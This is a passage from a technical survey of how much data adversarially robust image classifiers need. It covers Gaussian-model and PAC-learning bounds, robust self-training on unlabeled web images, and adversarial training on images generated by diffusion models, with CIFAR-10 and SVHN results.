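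Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, asked why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. They constructed a problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, and training can't get stuck at a poor solution. The inputs are nearly always whole numbers, and the correct output is a staircase, flat around each whole number and one step higher at the next. Given a few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is nearly right at every whole number. Robust training has to keep the output flat around each example, so it fits a staircase, and with only 40 examples it gets many of the steps wrong. With 25,000 examples, the data cover every whole number in the problem, and robust training becomes more accurate than ordinary training.

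The extra data is needed because the robust solution is more complicated than the ordinary one. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the staircase flat, so that the robust solution was also simple, adversarial training gave better results than normal training at every sample size they tried. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network also made fewer ordinary errors than a normally trained one, and its advantage was largest on small training sets. On subsets of CIFAR-10 it made more ordinary errors, but the difference shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that enough images would remove it.

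Raghunathan and colleagues note that they study standard accuracy, whereas the 2018 paper studied robust accuracy. Their result extends the data explanation to standard accuracy, but that explanation can't cover every case. According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), when one class is more common than the other in a Gaussian model, no classifier minimizes both the standard and the robust error, so more data can't remove the conflict between them.

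### Sharper results for simple data

Other researchers kept the original question and removed its simplifying assumptions. Dan and colleagues dropped the randomly drawn class means and the equal noise in every direction, and asked how far any learner must remain from the best possible robust error, for the worst Gaussian problem of a given difficulty. They measured difficulty by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. With equal noise in every direction it is

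$$r = \frac{2\,\|\mu - z\|_2}{\sigma}$$

where z is the shift within the budget that brings the class mean μ closest to zero. With n examples, the unavoidable excess error is then of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

apart from lower-order terms in r. Dan and colleagues also gave an efficient method that achieves this rate.

Ordinary learning follows the same formula with z set to zero. So in this model, robust learning is about as hard as ordinary learning on classes that the attacker has moved closer together. How much harder it is than the original problem depends on how much closer they get. For attacks measured by their ordinary length, Dan and colleagues found that the robust rate can be slower by a constant factor, by a power of d or by a factor exponential in d, depending on the budget and the distance between the classes. This supports the prediction that the amount of extra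 data needed varies by dataset, and it means that the √d factor applies to one particular setting.

Gaussian classes always overlap slightly, but real images rarely belong to two classes at once, such as horse and truck. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, therefore studied classes with a clear gap between them. The result depends on the width of the gap. If the gap is just wide enough for one linear classifier to withstand every attack, then for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same data, an ordinary classifier that keeps the largest possible distance from both classes has an error of order 1/n.

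The 2018 paper had left open whether robust learning could ever need more than √d times as much data as ordinary learning. Here it needs d times as much. Many lines separate the two classes, and an ordinary learner can use any of them, but only one is robust. Finding that line takes rare examples that lie right at the edge of each class.

If the gap is wider than the attack requires, the dimension drops out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a simple form of adversarial training then reaches a robust error of order

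$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n}$$

where Δ is the diameter of the data and γ is the width left over after the attack. This contradicts (e) as a general rule, since more coordinates need not mean more data when there is room to spare. They cite evidence that classes in real tasks tend to be well separated, which would put photographs in the easier case. But their theorem requires a *linear* classifier that separates the classes, or a linear one after a fixed transformation of the data. No linear classifier on raw pixels comes close to separating CIFAR-10, so neither case settles what a deep network needs.

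*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also finds the √d difference, in simplified versions of the networks behind language models. These networks receive labeled examples as part of their input and classify a new one without further training. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, such a network needs one example without an attacker and on the order of √d examples with an attacker. The assumptions differ from those of 2018. The noise stays constant as d grows, but the attacker's budget is large enough to cancel nearly the whole signal.

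### The worst case over all distributions

Every result so far assumes a particular kind of data. The main alternative is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which is the study of how many examples are enough to learn from a fixed family of classifiers *whatever the distribution*. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the family's VC dimension, v, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues listed robust learning in this framework as an open problem.

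The first general answer was partly discouraging. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 that no "proper" learner can learn robustly, even with unlimited data. A proper learner must return a member of the family. Adversarial training is proper because it searches for the best weights within one network design. In the construction, each classifier has different weak spots close to some of the data points. A learner can pick a classifier that is robust on all the training examples but has weak spots near examples the learner hasn't seen.

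A majority vote avoids this problem because no two classifiers share a weak spot, so the others outvote the one that fails. Montasser and colleagues proved that learners allowed to return majority votes can robustly learn every family with a finite VC dimension. But their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in v.

Two papers closed that gap in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, showed that a number of examples proportional to v is enough when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same and obtained the best possible rate without that assumption. Both used bagging: draw many random subsets of the training data, find the most robust classifier on each, and let the results vote. In the perfectly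 robust case, a robust error of at most η, with probability at least 1 − p, takes on the order of

$$\frac{v + \log(1/p)}{\eta}$$

examples. Ordinary learning has the same requirement up to a constant factor, so in the worst case robustness costs almost no extra data.

Linear classifiers show how both this and the 2018 theorem can be true, though the two seem to conflict. In d dimensions their VC dimension is about d, so some distributions require on the order of d examples even without an attacker. The Gaussian model is much easier. In the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, 24 examples were enough even under attack. An attacker can increase the number of examples an easy distribution requires without increasing the number the hardest one requires. Hanneke and Shaeiri draw the same distinction and describe the 2018 result as specific to a distribution.

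The 2026 results give some reason to doubt the prediction that better algorithms alone will stall. Both methods keep an idealized form of adversarial training and change only how they combine its results, yet they succeed where a single run can fail with any amount of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that future work try the same idea on real networks to reduce robust overfitting. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for CIFAR-10, because it needs more training examples than the VC dimension, which for a network with millions of weights is far larger than the dataset's 50,000 training examples. The methods could also require too much computation to be practical. Montasser proved that for some families the number of training runs must be exponential in v, no matter how much data is available.

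*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers reducing the need for data by letting a classifier fail on a small share of the permitted changes to each input. For some families of classifiers, allowing even a tiny share of failures brings the number of examples down to what ordinary learning needs. This weaker requirement suits changes that occur by chance. But an attacker who searches for a failure needs only one, so the saving doesn't carry over to robust accuracy as AutoAttack measures it.

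## Does the extra data need labels?

The 2018 theorem is about the number of labeled examples. Labels are expensive because someone has to look at every picture, but unlabeled pictures can be collected cheaply from the web. In May and June 2019, four research groups independently proposed that unlabeled pictures could supply most of the extra data that robust learning needs. Two groups tested this by adding hundreds of thousands of web images to CIFAR-10.

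### Why stability needs no label

When an attack succeeds, either the network had already mislabeled the original image or the attack changed its answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turned this observation into a bound on the robust error:

$$\Pr\big[\exists\,\delta: f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]\;\le\;\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]+\Pr\big[\exists\,\delta: f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]$$

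The first term on the right is the standard error, which depends on the true label y. The last term is the share of inputs on which some attack changes the network's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It doesn't depend on y, so a developer can measure and reduce it using unlabeled pictures.

On CIFAR-10, predictions that change under attack are a larger problem than errors on unmodified images. The network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unmodified test images, and at least another 41.5% are labeled correctly when unmodified but incorrectly when attacked. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, concluded from such figures that keeping predictions stable on new images is the key to robust accuracy. The existing labels already give good standard accuracy.

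The bound leaves open how many unlabeled pictures it takes to make a network stable on pictures it hasn't seen.

### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues worked out that number for the Gaussian model. Their learner averages n₀ labeled examples, enough for an ordinary error of at most one third, into a first classifier and uses it to guess a label for every unlabeled example. It then averages the unlabeled examples, after flipping the signs of those it guessed to be −1, and takes the result as its final weights. They proved that the expected robust error is at most 0.1% when the number of unlabeled examples is at least

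$$288\cdot n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

provided that ε²√(d/n₀) is larger than a fixed constant. If every example has a label, their bound is the same expression with 4 in place of 288. The two requirements therefore grow in the same way with the dimension d and differ only by a constant factor.

Wrong guesses do limited harm because right ones outnumber them. An example with the wrong label contributes −μ to the average instead of μ. If a share p of the guesses is wrong, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its full size while the noise stays about the same. The learner can compensate by using 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples. In the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 10 and a budget of 0.25, a classifier built from one labeled example guesses 84% of labels correctly. The signal shrinks to 0.68 of its full size, so about 52 unlabeled examples bring the typical robust error below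 1%, compared with 24 labeled ones. The published bounds differ by a much larger factor, 72, mostly because the proof uses a conservative step that allows the signal to shrink to one sixth.

Uesato and colleagues proved a matching result for the original 2018 setting, where one labeled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabeled ones are enough. Zhai and colleagues instead used the direction in which the unlabeled examples spread most. The examples form two clouds on opposite sides of zero, so this direction is roughly the line through the two class means. One labeled example then shows which end of the line is class +1. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabeled examples, many more than √d.

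All of this assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to one of the two classes. Carmon and colleagues also considered a mixture in which only a fraction α of the examples belong to either class and the rest are pure noise. The noise dilutes the signal, so the learner needs 1/α² times as many unlabeled examples in total, or four times as many if half are noise.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues carried the same procedure over to neural networks and called it robust self-training:

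1. Train an ordinary network on the labeled images, without any attacks.
2. Let this network assign a pseudo-label to every unlabeled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all the images, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were real.

The two networks have different jobs. The first only has to guess labels for unmodified images, and ordinary training is best at that. For the third step they used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that another group had proposed earlier in 2019. Its loss for an image x with label y is

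$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

where p_θ stands for the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards the right label on the unmodified image. The other term penalizes any attack that changes the network's probabilities, and it contains no label. The number β, here 6, sets the balance between them.

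For CIFAR-10, the unlabeled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that other researchers had built by typing words into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of it, but most of the collection shows none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh for everything else, represented by a million random images from the collection. The classifier told CIFAR-10 images from the others with 93.8% accuracy. They removed near-copies of the test images, which left about 66 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 images for each of the ten classes that the classifier was most confident about. The resulting 500,000 images still contained errors, including many supposed frogs and deer that were actually something else.

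The network trained on these images and the original 50,000 reached 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest PGD attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. RobustBench later scored the network trained with the extra images at 59.53% under AutoAttack. Its standard accuracy was also higher than the TRADES network's, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. In the staircase problem studied by Raghunathan and colleagues, 1,000 unlabeled points likewise removed most of the standard accuracy loss from robust training.

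The published TRADES network was slightly larger, so a fairer comparison uses the same network design with and without the additional images. Without the images, Carmon and colleagues reached 54.1% robust accuracy only by stopping early, because accuracy began to fall late in training. They saw no such decline when they added the images, so some of the gain came from preventing the overfitting that Rice and colleagues later studied in detail.

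The improvement also appeared in a test that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Carmon and colleagues trained networks to withstand random noise, then certified their robustness by classifying many noisy copies of each test image. The additional images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% for perturbations of up to 2/255.

Self-training on the same images without attacks raised standard accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and the resulting network had no robust accuracy. Altering the existing training images was also no substitute for adding new ones. Robust accuracy was 51.2% with Cutout and 47.4% with AutoAugment, two popular ways of altering images.

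### How much do the missing labels cost?

Carmon and colleagues could measure what true labels add on SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10, where nobody had labeled the 500,000 extra images. SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 images and another 531,000 easier ones, all labeled, so they could train with or without the extra labels. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core set alone, 86.0% with the extra images unlabeled and 86.4% with their true labels.

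The other groups ran similar tests by hiding labels in existing training sets. The last column of the table gives the share of the improvement from labeled images that remained when the labels were hidden. The papers use different attacks and networks, so only numbers in the same row can be safely compared.

| Experiment | Small labeled set only | With unlabeled images | With the same images labeled | Share of gain kept |
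|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 73,000 labels (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 labels (Zhai and colleagues) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels (Zhai and colleagues) | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 15% |

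Uesato and colleagues report that their method achieved over 95% of the improvement, slightly more than their accuracies imply. Even so, hiding the labels lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset.

The much smaller gains of Zhai and colleagues may come from the way they trained on unlabeled images. Instead of using pseudo-labels from a separate network, they trained the network to keep its own current prediction under attack, and with 5,000 labels that prediction was wrong on about 40% of unmodified test images. Carmon and colleagues tried a related method, which rewards stability on the unlabeled images without fixing a label for them, and it reached 56.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5% for fixed pseudo-labels. They suspected that a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough to provide good training targets for itself. This can't be the whole explanation,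 because Uesato and colleagues still gained 12.9 points from a method of this kind with 4,000 labels. However, fixed pseudo-labels worked better for them on CIFAR-10, and combining the two methods worked best. Although the instability term contains no label, a good guess at the label helps in practice.

Pseudo-labels can help even when many are wrong. Uesato and colleagues replaced some of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 with random wrong classes. Robust accuracy hardly changed until 20% of the labels were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were. They also used pseudo-labels from progressively weaker classifiers, whose errors are harder to average out because they follow a pattern. With 48% of these labels wrong, robust accuracy was still 6.3 points higher than without the unlabeled images. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to such errors, losing about 0.8 points of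 standard accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. This fits the idea that the unlabeled images mainly help the network learn to make stable predictions, for which a wrong label matters less.

In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019), Najafi, Maeda and colleagues gave each unlabeled image a probability for every class (a soft label) instead of a single guessed label. They defended against an attacker who can shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount. With some labels removed from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, their method made fewer errors under attack than ordinary pseudo-labeling or the same defense without unlabeled data.

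Their theory also covers cases where unlabeled data can do harm. It gives a guarantee only if the labeled share of the data exceeds a threshold they call the minimum supervision ratio. The threshold is low when an input strongly indicates its label and the network can capture that connection. When the connection is weak, training has to allow for unfavorable labels, and the guarantee is looser. CIFAR-10 appears to be a favorable case, since an ordinary network trained on it labels 96% of new images correctly.

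### Which images help, and how many?

Carmon and colleagues got about half the gain when they used 100,000 unlabeled images instead of 500,000, without changing the amount of labeled data. They thought the benefit would level off at around 500,000 images with their network and computing budget, and that larger networks and longer training would raise that point. They didn't trust the trend much, because they hadn't tuned the training for each amount. With 40,000 unlabeled images, their network did worse than the published TRADES network, which used no unlabeled images.

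They also removed labels from some CIFAR-10 images and added those images to the unlabeled pool. With 8,000 labels, the final network was more robust than the best one trained on all 50,000 labels without additional images. With 2,000 labels, it came within two points.

The relevance of the extra images also mattered. Adversarial training gained almost nothing when random images from Tiny Images replaced the mined ones. It still improved clearly when half the images were relevant, and with 80% it did nearly as well as with the full mined set. Networks trained for certified robustness were more sensitive to irrelevant images. When 20% or fewer of the extra images were relevant, these networks did worse than with no extra images.

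Uesato and colleagues had this problem when they selected their own images from Tiny Images. They kept images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. In the results below, all three networks have the same design, and a stronger attack targets several wrong classes in turn.

| Additional images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52.64% |
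| 200,000 | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 48.99% |

The published TRADES network scored 52.58% under this attack, so adding 200,000 images raised the score by less than one point and adding 500,000 lowered it. Uesato and colleagues blamed the many images in the larger set that belonged to none of the ten classes. They also noticed that their networks were no longer robust even on the training images, a sign that the networks were too small for the data. A network about three times as deep reached their record of 56.30% with 200,000 images, so most of the gain over TRADES appeared only when they enlarged the network along with the data.

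More recent work suggests that many of the additional images are redundant. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) grouped images by an ordinary network's internal representations. They favored images almost equally far from the two nearest group centers, which are hard for the network to classify, but kept some easier ones so that the final network wouldn't overfit to borderline cases. Their best methods reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabeled images. The number of images is therefore a crude measure of what robust training needs, although selecting a useful tenth usually requires having the full set first.

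### Did this refute the 2018 forecast?

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues still holds, and it applies to self-training too. A learner with labels for every example could ignore most of the labels and run self-training. If self-training succeeded with fewer total examples than the theorem requires, so would this learner, which would contradict the theorem. The lower bound therefore applies to the total number of labeled and unlabeled examples. Carmon and colleagues describe their result as a refinement, in which the increased requirement is "exclusively on unlabeled data".

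*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) extended this beyond Gaussian data to the worst case over all distributions. When some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, a learner that also uses unlabeled inputs can need arbitrarily fewer labels than a fully labeled robust learner. It needs about as many unlabeled inputs as the fully labeled method would use labeled ones, so the total amount of data does not fall. Ordinary, non-robust learning in the same framework offers no such saving in labels.

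The saving in labels mostly disappears when no classifier in the family is perfectly robust. If the best one has a robust error of 10%, a small number of labels guarantees only that the error will be no more than about 30%. Matching the 10% can take as many labels as training without unlabeled data. This case is more realistic for photographs, since nobody has found a perfectly robust network for them.

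The CIFAR-10 experiments partly support the forecast. The same 500,000 images raised standard accuracy by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 7 or 8, which is consistent with robust accuracy continuing to improve after standard accuracy has leveled off. Even with eleven times as many training images, though, the network misclassified about 40% of the test images under AutoAttack.

These gains did, however, rely on further labels. The classifier that selected the 500,000 images had trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that this was true even for the experiment with 8,000 labels. They argue that a selector trained on fewer labels would have done nearly as well, since a moderate share of irrelevant images did little damage. Uesato and colleagues also selected their web images with a network trained on CIFAR-10, and their search words served as weak labels.

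People had already decided which pictures belonged in an existing training set, so hiding its labels doesn't remove the effect of their selection. The CIFAR-10 labelers, for example, rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one object of the class. Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of this curation using 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images. Robust accuracy was 54.1% when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 and 48.6% when they came from the filtered web collection. It was 32.5% without unlabeled images, so even roughly selected pictures provided most of the benefit.

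Suitable images were also scarcer than one might expect from the size of the web. After taking 500,000 images from Tiny Images, Carmon and colleagues found that it could supply few more relevant ones, especially if every class needed the same number.

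## Can generated images take the place of new data?

The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images. Another source of images is generative models, which are networks that learn from a collection of images and then produce new ones of the same kind, as many as computing time allows. In 2021, two research teams added millions of generated images to CIFAR-10 and improved robust accuracy about as much as web images had.

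The generators had trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A generated picture of a horse can't add information about what horses look like, as a new photograph would, because everything in it comes from the original images, the generator's design or random numbers. So it is not obvious why a classifier should learn more from generated pictures than from the originals.

### The puzzle in the Gaussian model

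The Gaussian model makes the difficulty exact. Take the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 10 and a budget of 0.25, and suppose the learner has ten labeled examples. It averages them into the estimate ŵ and builds a generator that adds fresh noise to ŵ for class +1 and to −ŵ for class −1. It then draws m new examples and averages those in the same way. The resulting weights are

$$\tilde{w}=\hat{w}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\,g$$

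where g is a vector of standard normal noise. As m grows, the last term vanishes and the learner is back at ŵ, with the same robust error of about 15% as before. A smaller m only adds noise. Here the generator is a detour.

A generator does much better if its design forces all entries of the class mean to be equal. It then estimates one number instead of 10,000, and a single real example gives that number to within about 0.1 of its true value of 1. A classifier trained on a hundred samples from this generator has a robust error close to zero, although the learner started with only one real example.

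The added information about the world came from the assumption that the entries were equal, not from the samples. That assumption helped only because it was true. If half the entries had been −1, the same generator would have estimated a mean near zero and its samples would have been useless.

### The recipe

The method is robust self-training with generated images instead of web images. Researchers train a generative model on the original images and sample many new ones from it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same originals assigns the pseudo-labels, unless the generator can produce images of a requested class. During adversarial training, each batch mixes original and generated images in a fixed proportion. With a million generated images and 30% originals in each batch, the network trains on each original image almost nine times as often as on each generated one.

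The choice of generator mattered a great deal, and diffusion models have been the most useful kind. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images and teach a network to remove it. To produce a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. An older kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains one network to produce pictures while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. BigGAN and StyleGAN are examples. A third kind, the variational autoencoder, compresses pictures into short codes and learns to rebuild them.

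### The first results, in 2021

In March 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained a wide residual network with 36 million weights (*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*). Images from a diffusion model called DDPM raised its robust accuracy by 6.29 points, compared with 1.55 points for BigGAN and 1.07 for a variational autoencoder called VDVAE. Only the DDPM images stopped the late decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues had described. A network with 267 million weights reached 63.58% robust accuracy with the DDPM images.

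Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), a team led from Princeton University, independently found the same thing in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. Adding ten million DDPM images, selected from a pool of 15 million, raised the accuracy of a network with 46 million weights from 53.1% to 60.6% under AutoAttack. With ten million StyleGAN images, the same network reached 52.5%, slightly worse than with no generated images. Certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 reached 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues, who used 500,000 web images.

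Sehwag and colleagues also trained small networks on generated images alone. Training on a million DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real training images. Only the DDPM images did better than the real ones. Images from six GANs gave between 32.4% and 45.0%.

The DeepMind team then extended its experiments in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). With 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs of training, the large network reached 66.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier result without outside data, which used the same network design. An epoch here means training on 50,000 images, whatever the size of the full set. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, a million generated images raised the best result from 30.03% to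 33.49%.

For the 36-million-weight network, 500,000 web images gave 63.05%, a million DDPM images 60.73% and 100 million DDPM images 63.38%. The generated set that roughly matched the web set was 200 times as large, and the network trained on it for two and a half times as long. Generated images could therefore replace new photographs in this case, but each one helped much less.

### Even blurred images help a little

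Gowal and colleagues also tried a very crude generator. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to those numbers and drew 100,000 random samples. The resulting images are colored blurs, but mixing them with real images in a ratio of one to four still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The gain is small, but it is more than twice the 0.39-point spread among ten repeated runs without the generated images.

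The table compares this generator with four neural networks, using a million images from each and the mixing proportion that worked best. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. It compares the averages and spreads of the features that an image-recognition network computes for each set.

| Generator | FID | Samples most similar to another sample | Robust accuracy |
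|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Fitted Gaussian | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has the best FID but not the best robust accuracy. The third column predicts the order of robust accuracy better than FID does. To compute it, Gowal and colleagues pooled 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images, and found the closest match to each generated image. If the generator were perfect, about a third of the matches would come from each group. If most matches are other generated images, that suggests the generator keeps producing similar pictures or unrealistic ones.

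The test also detects copying. A generator that only reproduced its training images would have an excellent FID, but all its closest matches would be training images. For DDPM, 29.29% of the matches were training images and 29.17% were test images, which the generator never trained on. So its samples are not just lightly altered copies of the training set.

Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points with StyleGAN2 images, whereas Sehwag and colleagues gained nothing with StyleGAN images. One possible reason is that Gowal and colleagues tuned the proportion of real to generated images for each generator, while Sehwag and colleagues always filled half of each batch with real images.

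### When should robustness carry over to real images?

Gowal and colleagues gave a set of conditions under which training on generated images alone would work as well as training on the true distribution. They assumed a network with unlimited capacity and required that:

- the classifier that assigns pseudo-labels is right on every realistic image;
- the generator never produces an altered version of a realistic image that fools this classifier;
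- every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing.

In the proof, the first two conditions ensure that no two labels conflict within the attacker's reach of a realistic image, so an unlimited network can bring its robust error on generated images to zero. Because the generated images cover all realistic ones, its robust error on realistic images must also be zero. For a network of limited capacity, the last two conditions are not enough. The generator must match the true distribution exactly, or the network will use capacity on images that never occur.

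These conditions leave out the number of samples. Pure random noise would cover every possible image, but it would take impractically many samples to produce a picture of a horse. The conditions also fit the blurred images less well than Gowal and colleagues suggest. Their Gaussian varies in only 200 of 3,072 directions, so almost no real photograph is among the images it can produce, and the coverage condition fails. The result is better treated as an ideal case than as an explanation of the 0.93 points.

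The experiments suggest that moderate violations do limited damage. When a classifier with only 74.47% standard accuracy assigned the pseudo-labels, the 36-million-weight network still reached 58.15%, keeping more than half of the gain it made with a 95.68% accurate labeler. To test coverage, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the real data, so that they could control exactly how much of it the training set contained. They trained networks on 99% blurred images and 1% BigGAN images, and added the ten classes to that 1% one at a time. Larger networks benefited far more, and with all ten classes present, the largest was 17.37 points more robust than the smallest.

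BigGAN's images are easy to classify robustly, though. In a separate test, networks trained only on them were about 52 points more robust on new BigGAN images than on real test images. The gap was 5.74 points for DDPM with a million samples. Most of the DDPM-trained network's remaining errors on real images were therefore not due to a mismatch between generated and real images, since it made nearly as many errors on new DDPM images.

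Sehwag and colleagues took a different route and bounded how much robustness can be lost between the two distributions. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image drawn from D to the nearest input that classifier h gets wrong. For real images D and generated images D̃ with the same class proportions, they proved that

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;W(D,\tilde{D})$$

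where W is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated images, class by class, to turn their distribution into the real one. To see why, match each real image with a generated one. If the generated image is a distance b from its nearest error and a distance a from the real image, the real image is at most a + b from an error. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping the roles gives the other.

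The bound concerns an average distance, not the share of images that withstand attacks within a budget of 8/255, and W is hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues instead trained networks to tell real from generated images while an attacker altered both, and measured how quickly accuracy fell toward 50% as the attacker's budget grew. Without an attacker, a network could tell DDPM images from real ones 98.3% of the time. Very small changes made DDPM images, but not GAN images, almost impossible to tell from real ones. This measure ranked all seven generators correctly by the robust accuracy they produced, whereas FID was off by 1.7 places on average. A high value proves that W is large, but W may also be large when the value is low.

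With an unlimited supply of generated images, Sehwag and colleagues could also extend the 2018 experiments on training-set size. They trained small networks on between 2,000 and ten million StyleGAN images and tested them on new ones. As the training set grew, standard and robust accuracy both kept improving, and adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by less and less. For the simpler task of telling automobiles from trucks, that loss almost disappeared, as Raghunathan and colleagues had predicted by extrapolation. The attack used only four steps to save computing time, so the robust accuracies themselves are too high.

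### A better diffusion model

Diffusion models improved quickly after 2021. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) largely kept the training procedure of Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 model that can generate images of a requested class. EDM's CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM. With 50 million EDM images, the 267-million-weight network reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% standard accuracy. The previous record for robust accuracy with the same network and number of epochs was 66.11% under AutoAttack, using twice as many DDPM images. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy rose from 34.64% to 42.67%. Both new results also beat every network on RobustBench that had used outside images.

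Part of the gain appeared only with long training. After 400 epochs with a million images, the smaller network reached 63.35%, compared with 61.51% for the closest earlier result with DDPM images.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of generated images, still training this network for 400 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack both at the best point in training, which was chosen using separate validation images, and at the end.

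| Generated images | At the best point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy peaked after 91 epochs and then fell nine points. By the end of training, it was almost 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. With 500,000 generated images, robust accuracy no longer declined after its peak. Using 100 times as many generated images added less than two points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity.

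Once the decline is gone, longer training improves robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images, it rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best result, from 54.57% to 53.13%. At this scale, more images helped mainly because the network could keep learning from them.

The researchers also varied image quality by changing how many steps EDM takes to remove the noise. Each row of the table is based on a million images.

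| Steps | FID, class requested | Robust accuracy | FID, no class requested | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each pair of columns, a lower FID always goes with higher robust accuracy. FID is therefore useful for choosing a single generator's settings, even though it ranks different generators poorly. The differences beyond ten steps are small, but five repeated runs varied by only about 0.12 points.

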